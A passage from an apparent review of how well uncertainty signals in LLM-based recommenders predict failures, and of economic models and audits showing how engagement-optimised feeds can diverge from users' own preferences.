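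The correlation is weak partly because the test judges each list by a single held-out item, which is a noisy measure of the list's quality. Even an ideal measure of uncertainty would not correlate perfectly with it. But a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4 percent of the variation, so a high LiDu is very weak evidence about a single complaint. LiDu may help more in choosing which of a million lists to inspect first. In most of the datasets where the researchers could compare people with few and many recorded interactions, the correlation was also weaker for those with few, whose recommendations are most likely to suffer from missing information.

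### Separating the prompt from the recommendation

A language model's ranking also depends on the prompt, which usually lists the user's history and the candidate items. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Decomposition for LLM-based Recommendation*, Kweon, Jang and colleagues (2025) generated five rankings per user with the same prompt or slight variations of it. The quality of a user's rankings typically varied by about 30 percent of its average. Training the models on recommendation data reduced this to between 10 and 20 percent.

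To measure uncertainty, the researchers needed a probability for every possible ranking, but 20 candidates can appear in about 2.4 billion billion orders. Instead, they asked the model which single item the user would most like next and read off the probability it gave each candidate. With these probabilities, they could simulate complete rankings by drawing the first item, then the second from those that remained, and so on. They repeated this for five prompts per user.

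The spread of the resulting rankings is their *entropy*, written *H*. It is zero if the same ranking always comes out and grows as the probability spreads over more rankings. If *R* is the ranking and *P* the prompt, the total entropy splits into two parts:

H(R) = I(P; R) + average over prompts of H(R | P)

The first part, *I*(*P*; *R*), is *prompt uncertainty*, the mutual information between prompt and ranking. It is zero if every prompt leads to the same probabilities. The second part is *recommendation uncertainty*, the average entropy that remains when the prompt is fixed.

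Suppose only two rankings are possible and the researchers use two prompts. If each prompt gives each ranking a 50 percent chance, the total entropy is 0.69, all of it recommendation uncertainty. Now suppose the first prompt gives the first ranking a 90 percent chance and the second prompt gives it 10 percent. Each ranking's average chance is still 50 percent and the total is still 0.69, but recommendation uncertainty is only 0.33. The other 0.37 (figures are rounded) comes from the difference between the prompts.

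Kweon and colleagues reported this split for the 5 percent of MovieLens users with the most uncertain recommendations. For Llama3-8B, the total uncertainty was 2.485, with 2.016 from the recommendation and 0.469 from the prompt. For Gemma-7B, the two parts were almost equal, at 1.570 and 1.471. The totals are not comparable between models, because Llama3-8B was more uncertain overall than the other models but still recommended better.

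Performance improved as the researchers added films to the history in the prompt. With more than 25 films, performance fell and recommendation uncertainty rose. Performance also fell with more than 20 candidates, and the prompt accounted for a larger share of the uncertainty. The researchers attribute this to input order, since a longer list of candidates can appear in many more orders. Larger models were less sensitive to the prompt. These findings all come from the MovieLens data.

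Less uncertain recommendations tended to be better on all three datasets tested. *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) compares uncertainty signals directly. A later test of whether these signals predict failures requires such a comparison.

The split helps an investigator decide what to try next. High prompt uncertainty points to the way the operator prompts the model, so collecting more data about the user may not help. High recommendation uncertainty is harder to interpret, because the model may have too little data about the user or the user may like many different things. Low uncertainty in both parts doesn't prove that a recommendation is good, because a model that ranks the same blockbusters first for every prompt would have almost no uncertainty of either kind.

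### Why a learned variance cannot detect a wrong target

Li and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect uncertainty to track performance. Suppose a model outputs a prediction ẑ together with a variance σ², and *z* is the outcome in the logs. If the model assumes that outcomes follow a normal distribution, training minimizes the negative log-likelihood

L = (ẑ − z)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²)

The first term is large when the model makes a big error but claims a small variance. The second keeps the model from claiming a huge variance every time. To find the best variance for a given error, set the derivative of *L* with respect to σ² to zero:

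−(ẑ − z)² / (2σ⁴) + 1 / (2σ²) = 0

Multiplying by 2σ⁴ gives

σ² = (ẑ − z)²

Training pushes the learned variance towards the squared error on the logged outcome. When many cases look alike to the model, the best variance is their average squared error. That average includes both random noise and any systematic error that shows up in the logs, so a learned variance can sometimes reveal a systematic error that an ensemble misses because its members agree.

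The derivation doesn't cover all the methods in the experiments. Dropout and ensembles get their variance from disagreement between predictions, and nothing in their training forces that disagreement to match the error. The experiments found that this variance correlates with performance, but the derivation doesn't explain why.

In the formula, *z* is whatever the system logs, and no term represents the item's utility to the user. Suppose a video service predicts the share of a video that people will watch. For a video with a misleading title, the model predicts 0.90, while half the viewers watch 0.85 of it and the other half watch 0.95. The best variance is 0.0025, a standard deviation of 0.05, so high confidence in the prediction of watch share is justified. If viewers later decide that the video was worth 0.30 on the same scale, the prediction misses its utility by 0.60. If they had decided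 it was worth 0.90, the logs, the prediction and the variance would all have been the same.

Calibration can't detect a gap between how long viewers watch a video and whether they think it was worth watching, because it compares predictions only with logged watch time. Dropout and ensembles can't detect it either, because every version of the model learns to predict watch time. The operator could instead train a model on viewers' survey answers about whether the video was worth watching. The variance in that model's predictions would then reflect errors in predicting those answers, but not any difference between the answers and what viewers would think on reflection.

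## Testing whether low confidence predicts unwanted results

An operator could use a model's uncertainty to find bad results without asking anyone, but only if failures are more common among the results the model is unsure about. Researchers test this by freezing a set of rankings, giving each one an uncertainty score, and checking which rankings failed. They freeze the rankings because some methods also use uncertainty to reorder items, and a better order could be mistaken for better detection of failures.

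### Scoring frozen rankings

Suppose a system has produced ten rankings and four of them failed. The table lists them from the most confident to the least.

| Place in order of confidence | Outcome | Failure rate if the system keeps only the rankings down to this one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0% |
| 2 | Failure | 50% |
| 3 | Success | 33% |
| 4 | Success | 25% |
| 5 | Failure | 40% |
| 6 | Success | 33% |
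| 7 | Success | 29% |
| 8 | Failure | 38% |
| 9 | Success | 33% |
| 10 | Failure | 40% |

The *area under the curve for error detection*, or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success. Four failures and six successes make 24 pairs. If the results are ranked from most to least confident and the failures are in second, fifth, eighth and tenth place, they are more uncertain than one, three, five and six successes respectively. The AUROC is therefore (1 + 3 + 5 + 6) / 24 = 0.625. A perfect signal scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average. Below 0.5, the model tends to be more confident about its failures than its successes.

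The last column gives the *risk-coverage curve*. Coverage is the share of rankings the system keeps after setting aside the most uncertain, and risk is the failure rate among those it keeps. At 80 percent coverage, the risk is 38 percent, barely below the 40 percent for all ten rankings. The average of the column, about 0.32, is the area under this curve. A perfect signal would give 0.11, and a random order about 0.40.

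Setting aside more low-confidence rankings doesn't always lower the failure rate. Keeping two rankings instead of three raises it from 33 to 50 percent, because one of the two the model was most confident about was a failure. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) proved that a stricter threshold never lowers accuracy exactly when no band of confidence is more accurate on average than all the cases above it. An operator can check this condition on past cases before relying on a threshold.

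### Eight signals on four datasets

In *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, Wu, Chen and colleagues ran this test on recommendations by two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They took 1,000 cases from each of four datasets: news clicks, Amazon book reviews, Amazon film reviews and Yelp business reviews. Each case had a user's history and 20 candidates, including one that the user later clicked or rated highly. They counted a ranking as a failure if that item was missing from the top ten.

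A random order would fail half the time. Llama failed in 39 percent of cases overall, ranging from 30 percent for books to 45 percent for news.

Five of the eight signals come from a separate prompt that asks the model to choose one candidate by its letter. The other three require more runs of the model. The table gives the AUROC of each signal across all 4,000 cases.

| Signal | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
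| Highest probability of any candidate | 0.523 | 0.436 |
| Highest probability after temperature scaling | 0.524 | 0.538 |
| Margin between the two likeliest candidates | 0.519 | 0.432 |
| Entropy of the probabilities | 0.526 | 0.442 |
| Total probability of the items ranked in the top ten | 0.628 | 0.447 |
| Total entropy over five orders of the candidates | 0.546 | 0.559 |
| Disagreement among five sampled rankings | 0.533 | 0.381 |
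| Change in the top ten when the input changes | 0.542 | 0.437 |

Even the best signal predicts failure only weakly. When the researchers set aside the 20 percent of Llama's rankings with the least probability on the top ten, the failure rate among the rest was 35.5 percent. This means that about 55 percent of the 800 rankings they set aside were failures, so nearly half were false alarms. On news, no signal scored above 0.528 for Llama.

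The probability on the top ten has an advantage because failure is defined as missing the top ten. When Wu and colleagues changed the definition to missing the top five or top fifteen, the probability on the same number of items worked best. This measure also compares two answers from the same model. If the model gives high probability to a candidate in the letter prompt but ranks it fifteenth, the two answers conflict and the uncertainty score rises. Llama's AUROC fell by 0.103 when the probability was measured on the ten most probable candidates from the letter prompt instead of the ranking's top ten.

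Using more computation did not always improve detection. Sampling five rankings for every Llama case, including versions with altered input, took about 122 hours, while the letter prompt took eight.

### Why the best signal changes with the model

Six of the eight signals scored below 0.5 on Qwen, including the one that worked best on Llama. Both models often ranked candidates by their position in the input rather than by the user's tastes. Llama kept the input order in 7.1 percent of its rankings and reversed it in 39.0 percent. Qwen kept the input order in 48.9 percent and never reversed it.

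Llama's copied or reversed rankings failed 46 to 51 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, as expected from chance. Its other rankings failed about 30 percent of the time. When the researchers left out the copied and reversed rankings, the probability on the top ten still had an AUROC of 0.612, so those rankings don't account for its success on Llama.

On Qwen, the same tendency probably made bad rankings look certain. With the letter prompt, Qwen gave candidate A the highest probability in 82 percent of cases. A ranking that copies the input order keeps A in the top ten, so it seems confident even though it doesn't reflect the user's preferences. If Qwen instead ranks the items by their merits, A may fall out of the top ten, which makes a better ranking seem uncertain. Averaging the letter probabilities over several candidate orders raised this signal's AUROC on Qwen by 0.190, to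 about 0.64. The entropy signal already averages over five orders, which may be why it came first on Qwen.

Temperature scaling also helped Qwen much more than Llama. The fitted temperature was about 8.6 for Qwen and 1.2 for Llama, so Qwen's raw probabilities were far too extreme. Scaling can change which cases look most certain when there are 20 candidates, but not when there are two labels. Because a good result on one model is poor evidence that a signal will work on another, an operator has to test each signal on the model and prompt in use.

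### Unpopular items and missing evidence

The probability on the top ten was less useful when the item the user chose was unpopular. In the 1,312 such cases, which Wu and colleagues analyzed separately, its AUROC on Llama fell from 0.628 to 0.547. The next best signal scored 0.527, and the difference could be due to chance.

Much of the fall probably comes from a different mix of cases. The signal barely worked for news even in the full set, and news made up two thirds of the unpopular cases but only a quarter of the original ones. Almost all these news items had no clicks in the training data, so they were new rather than unpopular. The AUROC stayed the same on Yelp but fell from 0.673 to 0.643 for books and from 0.579 to 0.529 for films, perhaps because the language model knows less about obscure titles, though the benchmark did not test this.

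Detecting a failure also doesn't reveal what information was missing. An uncertainty score of 0.6, for example, could come from a short user history or a missing item description. The researchers separately shortened the history and removed parts of the item text, then measured how well each signal identified which change had hurt the ranking more. Signals that give a single number had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.53.

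A signal that measured the effect of each change separately scored 0.675. However, the researchers counted any improvement from removing information as zero and excluded ties, which left 1,819 of the 4,000 cases. Shortening the history improved the ranking in half of all cases, partly because the model copied the input order less often. When they counted improvements as well as harm, the signal's score fell to 0.496. A large change in the list shows that the information affected the model, but not whether it helped.

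### Predicting the quality of search results

Search researchers have worked on the same problem, which they call *query performance prediction*, since at least 2002. They estimate how good a query's results are before anyone has judged them. Some predictors use only the query, while others also use the results. For example, *normalized query commitment* measures how widely the top documents' scores are spread, and *weighted information gain* measures how far those scores exceed the average for the collection. *Query feedback* adds words from the top results to the query, searches again and measures how many of the same documents appear.

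Chifu, Déjean and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction*, tested such predictors on four collections, with word-matching and neural rankers. The predictions did not correlate strongly with the actual quality of the results. Predictors that worked to some extent on two collections failed on the others, and the choice of collection mattered more than the choice of ranker. Using the predictions to decide how to process each query improved results only marginally.

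Predicting result quality from scores is harder with neural rankers because, as *Revisiting Query Variants* (2025) explains, the distribution of their scores is often a poor guide to whether the results are good. The paper proposes improving the estimate with predictions for similar queries. *RAQG-QPP* (2026) extends this approach and tests it on systems with neural retrieval and reranking. Another method, described in *Query Performance Prediction using Relevance Judgments Generated by Large Language Models* (2024), adds random noise to the query's embedding and measures how much the results change.

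Training a predictor on labeled queries does not always help. *On Coherence-based Predictors for Dense Query Performance Prediction* (2023) reports that a trained predictor built on BERT did worse on more advanced retrievers, where simpler methods could outperform it.

When language models rerank search results, agreement among repeated rankings offers another signal. *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?* compares each model's main ranking with 20 sampled ones. Across four models, agreement correlated at 0.34 to 0.39 with a measure that rewards putting relevant passages near the top. Having a language model judge each passage separately gave correlations of 0.27 to 0.37. When the researchers measured only the share of relevant passages in the top ten, judging passages separately did better than agreement for three of the four models, with correlations as high as 0.55.

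Disagreement among rankings can also be a false alarm. If 40 passages answer a query, five runs may put different passages in the top ten and all produce excellent results.

### Setting aside uncertain click predictions

In *selective prediction*, a system acts only on the predictions it is most confident about. Paliwal, Majumder and Kaveri (2024), in *Predictive Relevance Uncertainty for Recommendation Systems*, tested whether this works for click models. They measured the chance that the model scores a clicked item above an unclicked one (the AUC), before and after discarding uncertain predictions.

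On Avazu, a dataset of clicks on mobile ads, discarding the most uncertain 10 percent lowered the AUC with one of the two click models. It fell by 0.013 when dropout estimated the uncertainty and by 0.004 when an ensemble did. Two methods based on distance from the training data also lowered it. Dropout worked better on MovieLens, where it raised the AUC by 0.004.

Paliwal and colleagues say the failures occur because clicks are rare and because clicked and unclicked cases often look alike. On Avazu, dropout assigned high uncertainty to the clicks that the model predicted most confidently, so discarding uncertain cases removed the easiest clicks. The predictions for the remaining cases did not change, so AUC fell because dropout had marked the wrong cases for removal.

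The researchers proposed measuring how far a new case is from training examples that the model predicts well. On Avazu, this raised the AUC by up to 0.007 in the same test. *Selective Test-Time Compute Scaling for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2026) describes a method that keeps uncertain cases and spends more computation on them. The paper reports improvements on four datasets and in a seven-day live test, at 2.8 times the computation. But the method also removes poorly trained inputs from every prediction, so the overall gain doesn't show how much the uncertainty signal contributed.

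Some recommenders are more accurate when they are more confident. *Conf-GNNRec* (2025) found this for models that represent users and items as a network, but describes fully accurate confidence as nearly impossible.

### Failures the model is confident about

A warning on the 20 percent of rankings that Llama's best confidence signal rated least confident would have missed about 72 percent of Llama's failures in the benchmark. Not all of the missed failures were rated highly confident.

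Some confident predictions fail because people's tastes have changed. Doku used a basic recommender to predict MovieLens ratings and treated predictions based on few earlier ratings as uncertain. For new users, discarding the most uncertain 25 percent of predictions lowered the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 stars. When the recommender learned from early ratings and predicted later ones, discarding 10 percent lowered the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but discarding 25 percent raised it to 1.035. Under this measure, predictions for a user with hundreds of old ratings count as confident even if the user's tastes have changed. Disagreement among five models predicted errors better in this test, and discarding the 25 percent of predictions with the most disagreement lowered the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

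Unfamiliar items can also receive confident scores. Paliwal and colleagues kept documentaries out of the training data, then added random noise to the embeddings of a quarter of the documentary test cases. Many of the altered cases received highly confident predictions. Dropout and the ensemble both had AUROCs of about 0.46 for recognizing documentaries, which is worse than guessing. The noise was artificial, so how often this happens in a real service is unclear.

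Training methods can produce overconfidence too. Many recommenders learn by comparing the item a user chose with a small sample of other items instead of the whole catalogue. *gSASRec* (2023) shows that this can make the predicted probabilities of top items far too high, even if the items are ranked correctly.

Finally, *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?* notes that a ranker can be highly consistent while misjudging the same passage in every run. Embedding models that ignore negation or prefer short documents make this kind of mistake. All these failures are errors in predicting the model's own target.

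### What the tests count as a failure

Almost all the recommendation tests define failure by a missing click, purchase or other logged choice. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, a list fails if one known item is outside the top ten, even if the user would have loved the ten items there. *VQPP* (2026), a benchmark for video search, likewise has only one correct video for each query. Text search tests usually rely on the judgments of assessors instead of the people who searched.

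This definition can leave out unwanted results entirely. Suppose 400 of 1,000 lists omit the item the user clicked, while another 300 include it but the user regrets the click. A signal that flags exactly those 400 lists has a perfect AUROC of 1, yet it misses all 300 regretted clicks.

Another problem with Doku's tests on shopping data is that the "confidence" score was the predicted probability of a purchase. On one dataset, 11.6 percent of the sessions with high scores ended in a purchase, compared with 1.7 percent of those with low scores. This difference doesn't show that low scores identified wrong predictions.

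Doku's film tests come closer to users' own judgments because they use ratings, but each rating covers one film rather than the whole list. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) also uses ratings and reports that people predict their own ratings better than recommenders do. It cites a field experiment in which people's forecasts were less accurate when they felt less sure, but this is evidence about people's confidence, not a model's. To test whether a model's low confidence predicts unwanted results, an operator could ask users about a random sample of frozen lists and calculate the AUROC from their answers.

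## Why a correctly predicted click can still be unwanted

Kleinberg and colleagues explain how a system can correctly predict what users will do and still give them results they don't want, even if the operator wants only to make them happy. In their example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. The operator of a feed makes the same mistake by treating time spent as a sign of enjoyment.

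### Two selves in one session

Their model divides the user into a reflective self, who decides whether to open the app, and an impulsive self, who can keep the session going. The impulsive self responds only to the item the user has just seen. If that item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. The model has four quantities, shown here with invented values.

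| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Average value of an item while the reflective self is interested | 2 |
| W | Value of spending the same time elsewhere | 1 |
| q | Chance, after each item, that reflective interest continues | 0.8 |
| p | Chance, after each item, that impulse carries the user on | 0.5 |

The user gains *v* − *W* from each item while the reflective self is interested. This phase lasts 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q) items on average. Impulse may then prolong the session by an average of p + p² + … = p/(1 − p) items. The user gets nothing from these extra items and loses *W* on each. Adding the two phases gives

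expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

These formulas hold when expected utility is zero or positive. If it is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, so both quantities are zero.

Suppose the operator tests two changes to the feed. One makes the content harder to stop viewing, and the other makes the user's real interest last longer.

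| Version of the feed | p | q | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Stronger impulse | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Longer interest | 0.5 | 0.875 | 9 | 7 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from six items to nine, but one cuts the user's utility by three quarters and the other raises it by three quarters. Average session length therefore doesn't show whether a change helped or harmed the user. A model that predicts nine items is correct in both cases, so any harm to the user comes from objective conflict.

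If the operator can change only *p*, the setting that produces the longest sessions gives the user no net utility. Raising *p* always lengthens the session and lowers utility. In the example, utility reaches zero when p/(1 − p) = 5, or *p* = 5/6. The session then lasts ten items, and the losses on the last five cancel the gains on the first five. If *p* rises further, the reflective self expects a loss and stops opening the app. The operator sees sessions grow steadily until the user suddenly quits. In a real service, usage would probably fall more gradually because users differ in how much impulsive use they will tolerate.

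Appealing to impulse isn't always harmful, since more tempting items can also be better. Suppose *v* rises with *p*, so that v = 2 + p, while *q* and *W* stay the same. Utility is 5 when *p* is zero, peaks at about 6.5 when *p* is 0.55, and falls to zero when *p* is about 0.90. Over that range, sessions lengthen steadily from 5 items to about 14.5, so longer sessions accompany higher utility only until *p* reaches 0.55.

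Session length can also mislead when impulse plays no part. A repair course might have videos worth 2 each and hold the viewer's interest for five videos on average. With *W* at 1 and *p* at zero, its utility is 5. A padded version holds interest for ten videos worth 1.3 each, so its utility is 3. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, in their model, whenever the content with the longest sessions isn't the content with the highest utility, it either appeals more to impulse or holds interest longer with less valuable items.

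Showing more choices on the screen makes an impulsive click more likely. If each thumbnail independently has a 10 percent chance of triggering one, a page with ten thumbnails has about a 65 percent chance. But more thumbnails also give the reflective self better options. In an extended version of the model, the number of choices that maximizes session length tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, though it can be lower.

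### Popular items that crowd out favorites

Clicks can mislead even when people always choose what is best for them, because a click shows that someone chose an item but not how much they valued it. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) studied the consequences in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, using a model of popular and niche items.

On each visit, the system shows two items, and the user chooses one or neither. Popular items have the same base value for everyone. Niche items have a base value of (1 − *n*)/*n* for a small share *n* of users, called fans, and −1 for everyone else, so their average value is zero. The value of each item varies randomly around its base value. The chance of a click is *S*/(1 + *S*), where *S* is the sum of e^*V* for the two items and *V* is an item's base value to the user.

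Suppose 1 percent of users are fans, so a niche item is worth 99 to them, and a popular item is worth 1 to everyone. A list of two popular items gets a click on 84 percent of visits. If the system replaces one of them with a niche item, the chance of a click falls to 76 percent for most users and rises to almost 100 percent for fans. In 1,000 first visits, the mixed list gets about 758 clicks instead of 845.

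Finding a fan adds few clicks, because fans already click on most visits and can click only once per visit, but it raises the fan's average utility from about 1.9 to 99 per visit. Besbes and colleagues proved that if fans are rare enough, the operator gets the most clicks by showing everyone only popular items. How rare fans must be depends on how much the operator values future visits.

The policy that Besbes and colleagues propose starts with one item of each type. After every choice, it updates the probability that the user is a fan, and if this falls below the original share *n*, it switches to two popular items. When fans are very rare, one visit is usually enough to distinguish them from other users, because fans choose the niche item practically every time and other users choose it only 9 percent of the time.

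The table compares this policy with showing only popular items. The weight in the first column is the value the operator places on each visit relative to the one before, so zero means only the current visit counts.

| Weight on the next visit | Change in clicks | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

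An operator who looks far enough ahead can therefore raise average utility a lot while losing almost no clicks. But the gain goes to the fans, and everyone else gets a slightly worse list at first. The gain also depends on how strongly fans value niche items, and measuring it assumes that one person's 99 and another's 1 are on the same scale. In simulations with other distributions of value, a policy that wasn't given those distributions in advance also raised utility while losing few clicks, as long as a few users valued niche items highly enough.

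In this model, the conflict also limits the system's information about users. If it shows only popular items, it gets no data on who the fans are. An investigator would find uncertainty about a user's tastes, but an operator who maximizes clicks has no reason to resolve it.

### When the most valuable item goes unwatched

Recommending whatever is worth most to the user doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) mention that one of them ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later, then eventually watched the film on a 15-hour flight, with fewer alternatives.

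In their model, each option has an *enrichment* value, which is what the user really wants from it, and a *temptation* value, which is its immediate appeal. People choose the option with the highest weighted average of the two. The example below uses invented scores, with a weight of 0.4 on enrichment and 0.6 on temptation.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |
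| Thriller | 5 | 7 | 6.2 |
| Scrolling on a phone | 2 | 7 | 5.0 |

If the service recommends only the documentary, the user scrolls on their phone instead and gets an enrichment of 2. Recommending the thriller raises this to 5. On a flight without a phone connection, the user might watch the documentary if it were the only recommendation and get an enrichment of 8, but adding the thriller would lower this to 5. The best recommendation therefore depends on what else the user could be doing, which the service usually can't detect.

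Temptation affects ratings too. Anwar and colleagues assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it, because rating takes more thought. But if raters weighted enrichment and temptation equally, the thriller would still score 6.0 and the documentary 5.0, so an operator who ranked the two by ratings would put the less enriching one first.

### Whose preference counts

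Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the user's actual preferences, but there is a serious case for trusting behaviour instead. When people choose something, they give up time or money for it, which a survey answer doesn't require. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford describes people who say they would pay more for healthy food but order the cheap burger every time. He thinks the view that behaviour reveals what people want is partly true. Likewise, the unwatched DVD could mean that temptation got in the way, or that its owner liked the idea of the film more than the film itself.

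Behaviour can still be useful evidence in the formal models. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that maximizing session length gives users nearly the highest possible utility if no content appeals much to impulse and all of it has roughly equal value. In the popular-and-niche model, the policy that raises utility identifies the fans entirely from their choices. Those choices accurately reflect what each person prefers, and the harm comes from adding up clicks as if they all had equal value.

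Some economists object to the idea that a person's reflective self holds their true preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize attempts to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that these attempts treat a person as an inner rational agent trapped inside a flawed psychology. If there is no such agent, an operator who claims to serve the user's real preferences may be serving its own view of how the user should spend an evening.

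*The econ within or the econ above* defends the idea of corrected preferences without assuming an inner agent. It bases them on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how well the person reasons. Someone who plans to stop watching at eleven, watches until two and wishes they hadn't has attitudes that don't fit together, whichever part of the mind led them to keep watching. But the mismatch alone doesn't show whether the late night was a mistake or the plan was too strict.

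People's choices can change with circumstances that seem irrelevant, and Thoma (2020) asks how economists can then judge welfare by people's own preferences. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* distinguishes approaches that assume true preferences don't depend on context from those that give the consumer the last word. Under the first approach, someone who plans to watch a documentary and then picks a comedy has made a mistake at one of those moments, while under the second, both choices may count.

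Ashton and Franklin (2022) suggest looking at *meta-preferences*, or preferences about preferences. A person with a guilty pleasure, for example, may enjoy a film but wish they didn't. Considering meta-preferences gives the user a say in which desire counts, although a wish to have better taste can be as fleeting as the wish to watch another video. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, are more sceptical. They argue that recommender systems lack a coherent normative foundation, even though researchers often justify these systems as satisfying preferences.

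The worked example depends only partly on how this debate turns out. It gives no value to the items that impulse adds. If each were worth 0.5, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 would lower utility from 4.5 to 3 instead of from 4 to 1. Longer sessions still hurt the user as long as the extra items are worth less than *W*, the value of the same time elsewhere. If they are worth more, the user gains from staying and the operator was right to keep the session going. The practical question is whether the last half hour was better than what the person would otherwise have done, and it may have been worse even if the reflective self is wrong about some things.

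### Whether users can correct the system

In the two-selves model, users leave once a visit is no longer worth it. This keeps their expected utility from falling below zero but doesn't raise it above zero. Even this protection requires users to foresee the downsides of a visit. With *p* at 0.9 in the original example, each visit has a utility of −4, but someone who underestimates the pull of the feed may keep coming back.

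When the user has a better alternative, the operator can't raise *p* as far before the user quits. If *W* rises from 1 to 1.5 and the operator can still change only *p*, the limit on *p* falls from 0.83 to 0.625, and the longest possible session falls from ten items to fewer than seven. The user is better off than before, but gains nothing from the feed beyond what the alternative offers.

Competitors may not offer a better alternative, however. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models operators that can make their services more addictive. People prefer to join less addictive services, but those who join several spend more of their attention on the more addictive ones. Competing operators therefore need a service good enough to join, but can take attention from rivals by making it more addictive. Competition makes services worse when people have little attention to spare, because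 the incentive to take attention from rivals is then stronger. When attention is plentiful, a monopolist chooses a highly addictive service and competition improves it. Operators that earn money only from a fixed price have no reason to make a service addictive, although users are not always better off after accounting for the price.

*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies an operator that loses revenue when dissatisfied users stay away. This loss gives the operator an incentive to show content that pleases users, even if other content would earn more immediately. The incentive can be stronger if people who leave rarely return. The operator then earns less overall, but it may choose more satisfying content, and people may use the service more. By the same logic, notifications that bring people back could weaken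 the operator's incentive to keep them satisfied.

Creators also respond to the ranking objective. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who can add tricks that attract engagement without helping users. If all users are alike and content has some positive baseline value to them, ranking by engagement leaves them worse off than random recommendations would. With two kinds of user, either method can be better for users. The paper suggests that ranking by engagement may fail to keep users in the long run, especially when they can switch to other platforms.

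Software that compares platforms for the user could make switching easier. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models personal agents that collect recommendations from competing platforms, each of which can exaggerate how relevant its items are. If the agents accept these claims without checking them, one possible equilibrium is that every platform claims perfect relevance and the user's choice is no better than random. An agent can learn which platforms to trust only from items the user has consumed, so it needs more experience as the number of platforms grows. In a market simulated with Amazon data, checking past claims helped correct the exaggeration, but average utility was still lower than if users had stayed with their original platform.

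Users can also try to steer a system without leaving it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) describes someone who wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. The listener can deliberately refuse to start the singer's music, but once it is playing, they keep listening on impulse. Suppose this listener stays for ten songs when the singer's music starts and four when calm music starts. To make calm music the better choice for a system that maximizes listening time, the listener has to accept the singer less than 40 percent of the time. Each refusal gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so refusing is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead. Other listeners who do want the singer make this harder, because their behaviour shapes what the system plays by default. Shirali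 found that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead users need to look.

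## Measuring conflicts between objective and preference in deployed systems

A formal model can show that a system could predict clicks correctly and still serve its users badly, but finding out whether a deployed system does so requires data from that system. Outsiders rarely have the operator's logs, so they collect the results the system showed people, find a comparable set it did not choose, and ask the same people about both. Operators can also change the ranking for some users and track the effects over the following weeks.

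### Asking Twitter users about their own feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports such an audit, run on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. The researchers recruited American adults through CloudResearch Connect, where people complete online tasks for pay. Participants had to use Twitter at least a few times a week, follow at least 50 accounts and use Chrome.

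A browser extension copied the first ten tweets from each person's personalized timeline and covered the page while it worked, so nobody could read the tweets in advance. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. This reverse-chronological list reflects whom the person chose to follow, but not any prediction of what they will click. Neither list contained advertisements.

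Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order. The main question began "When you use Twitter, do you want to be shown tweets like", followed by the author's name. The possible answers were no, indifferent and yes. They also rated the emotions each tweet expressed and the emotions they felt when reading it. If they considered a tweet political, they said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and right.

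An earlier version of the paper (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) gives more detail about recruitment. People could take part once in each of four waves. The survey took about half an hour and paid $10. Of 2,504 sign-ups, 1,730 produced usable responses, from 806 people. In most of the other cases, the person did not complete the data collection or failed attention checks. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both lists.

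To measure each effect, the researchers averaged each person's answers for each list and took the difference between the two averages. They divided the average of these differences across people by the standard deviation of people's averages for the chronological list, so an effect of 0.5 is half the usual spread between people.

| Measure | Personalized list minus chronological list, in standard deviations |
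|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

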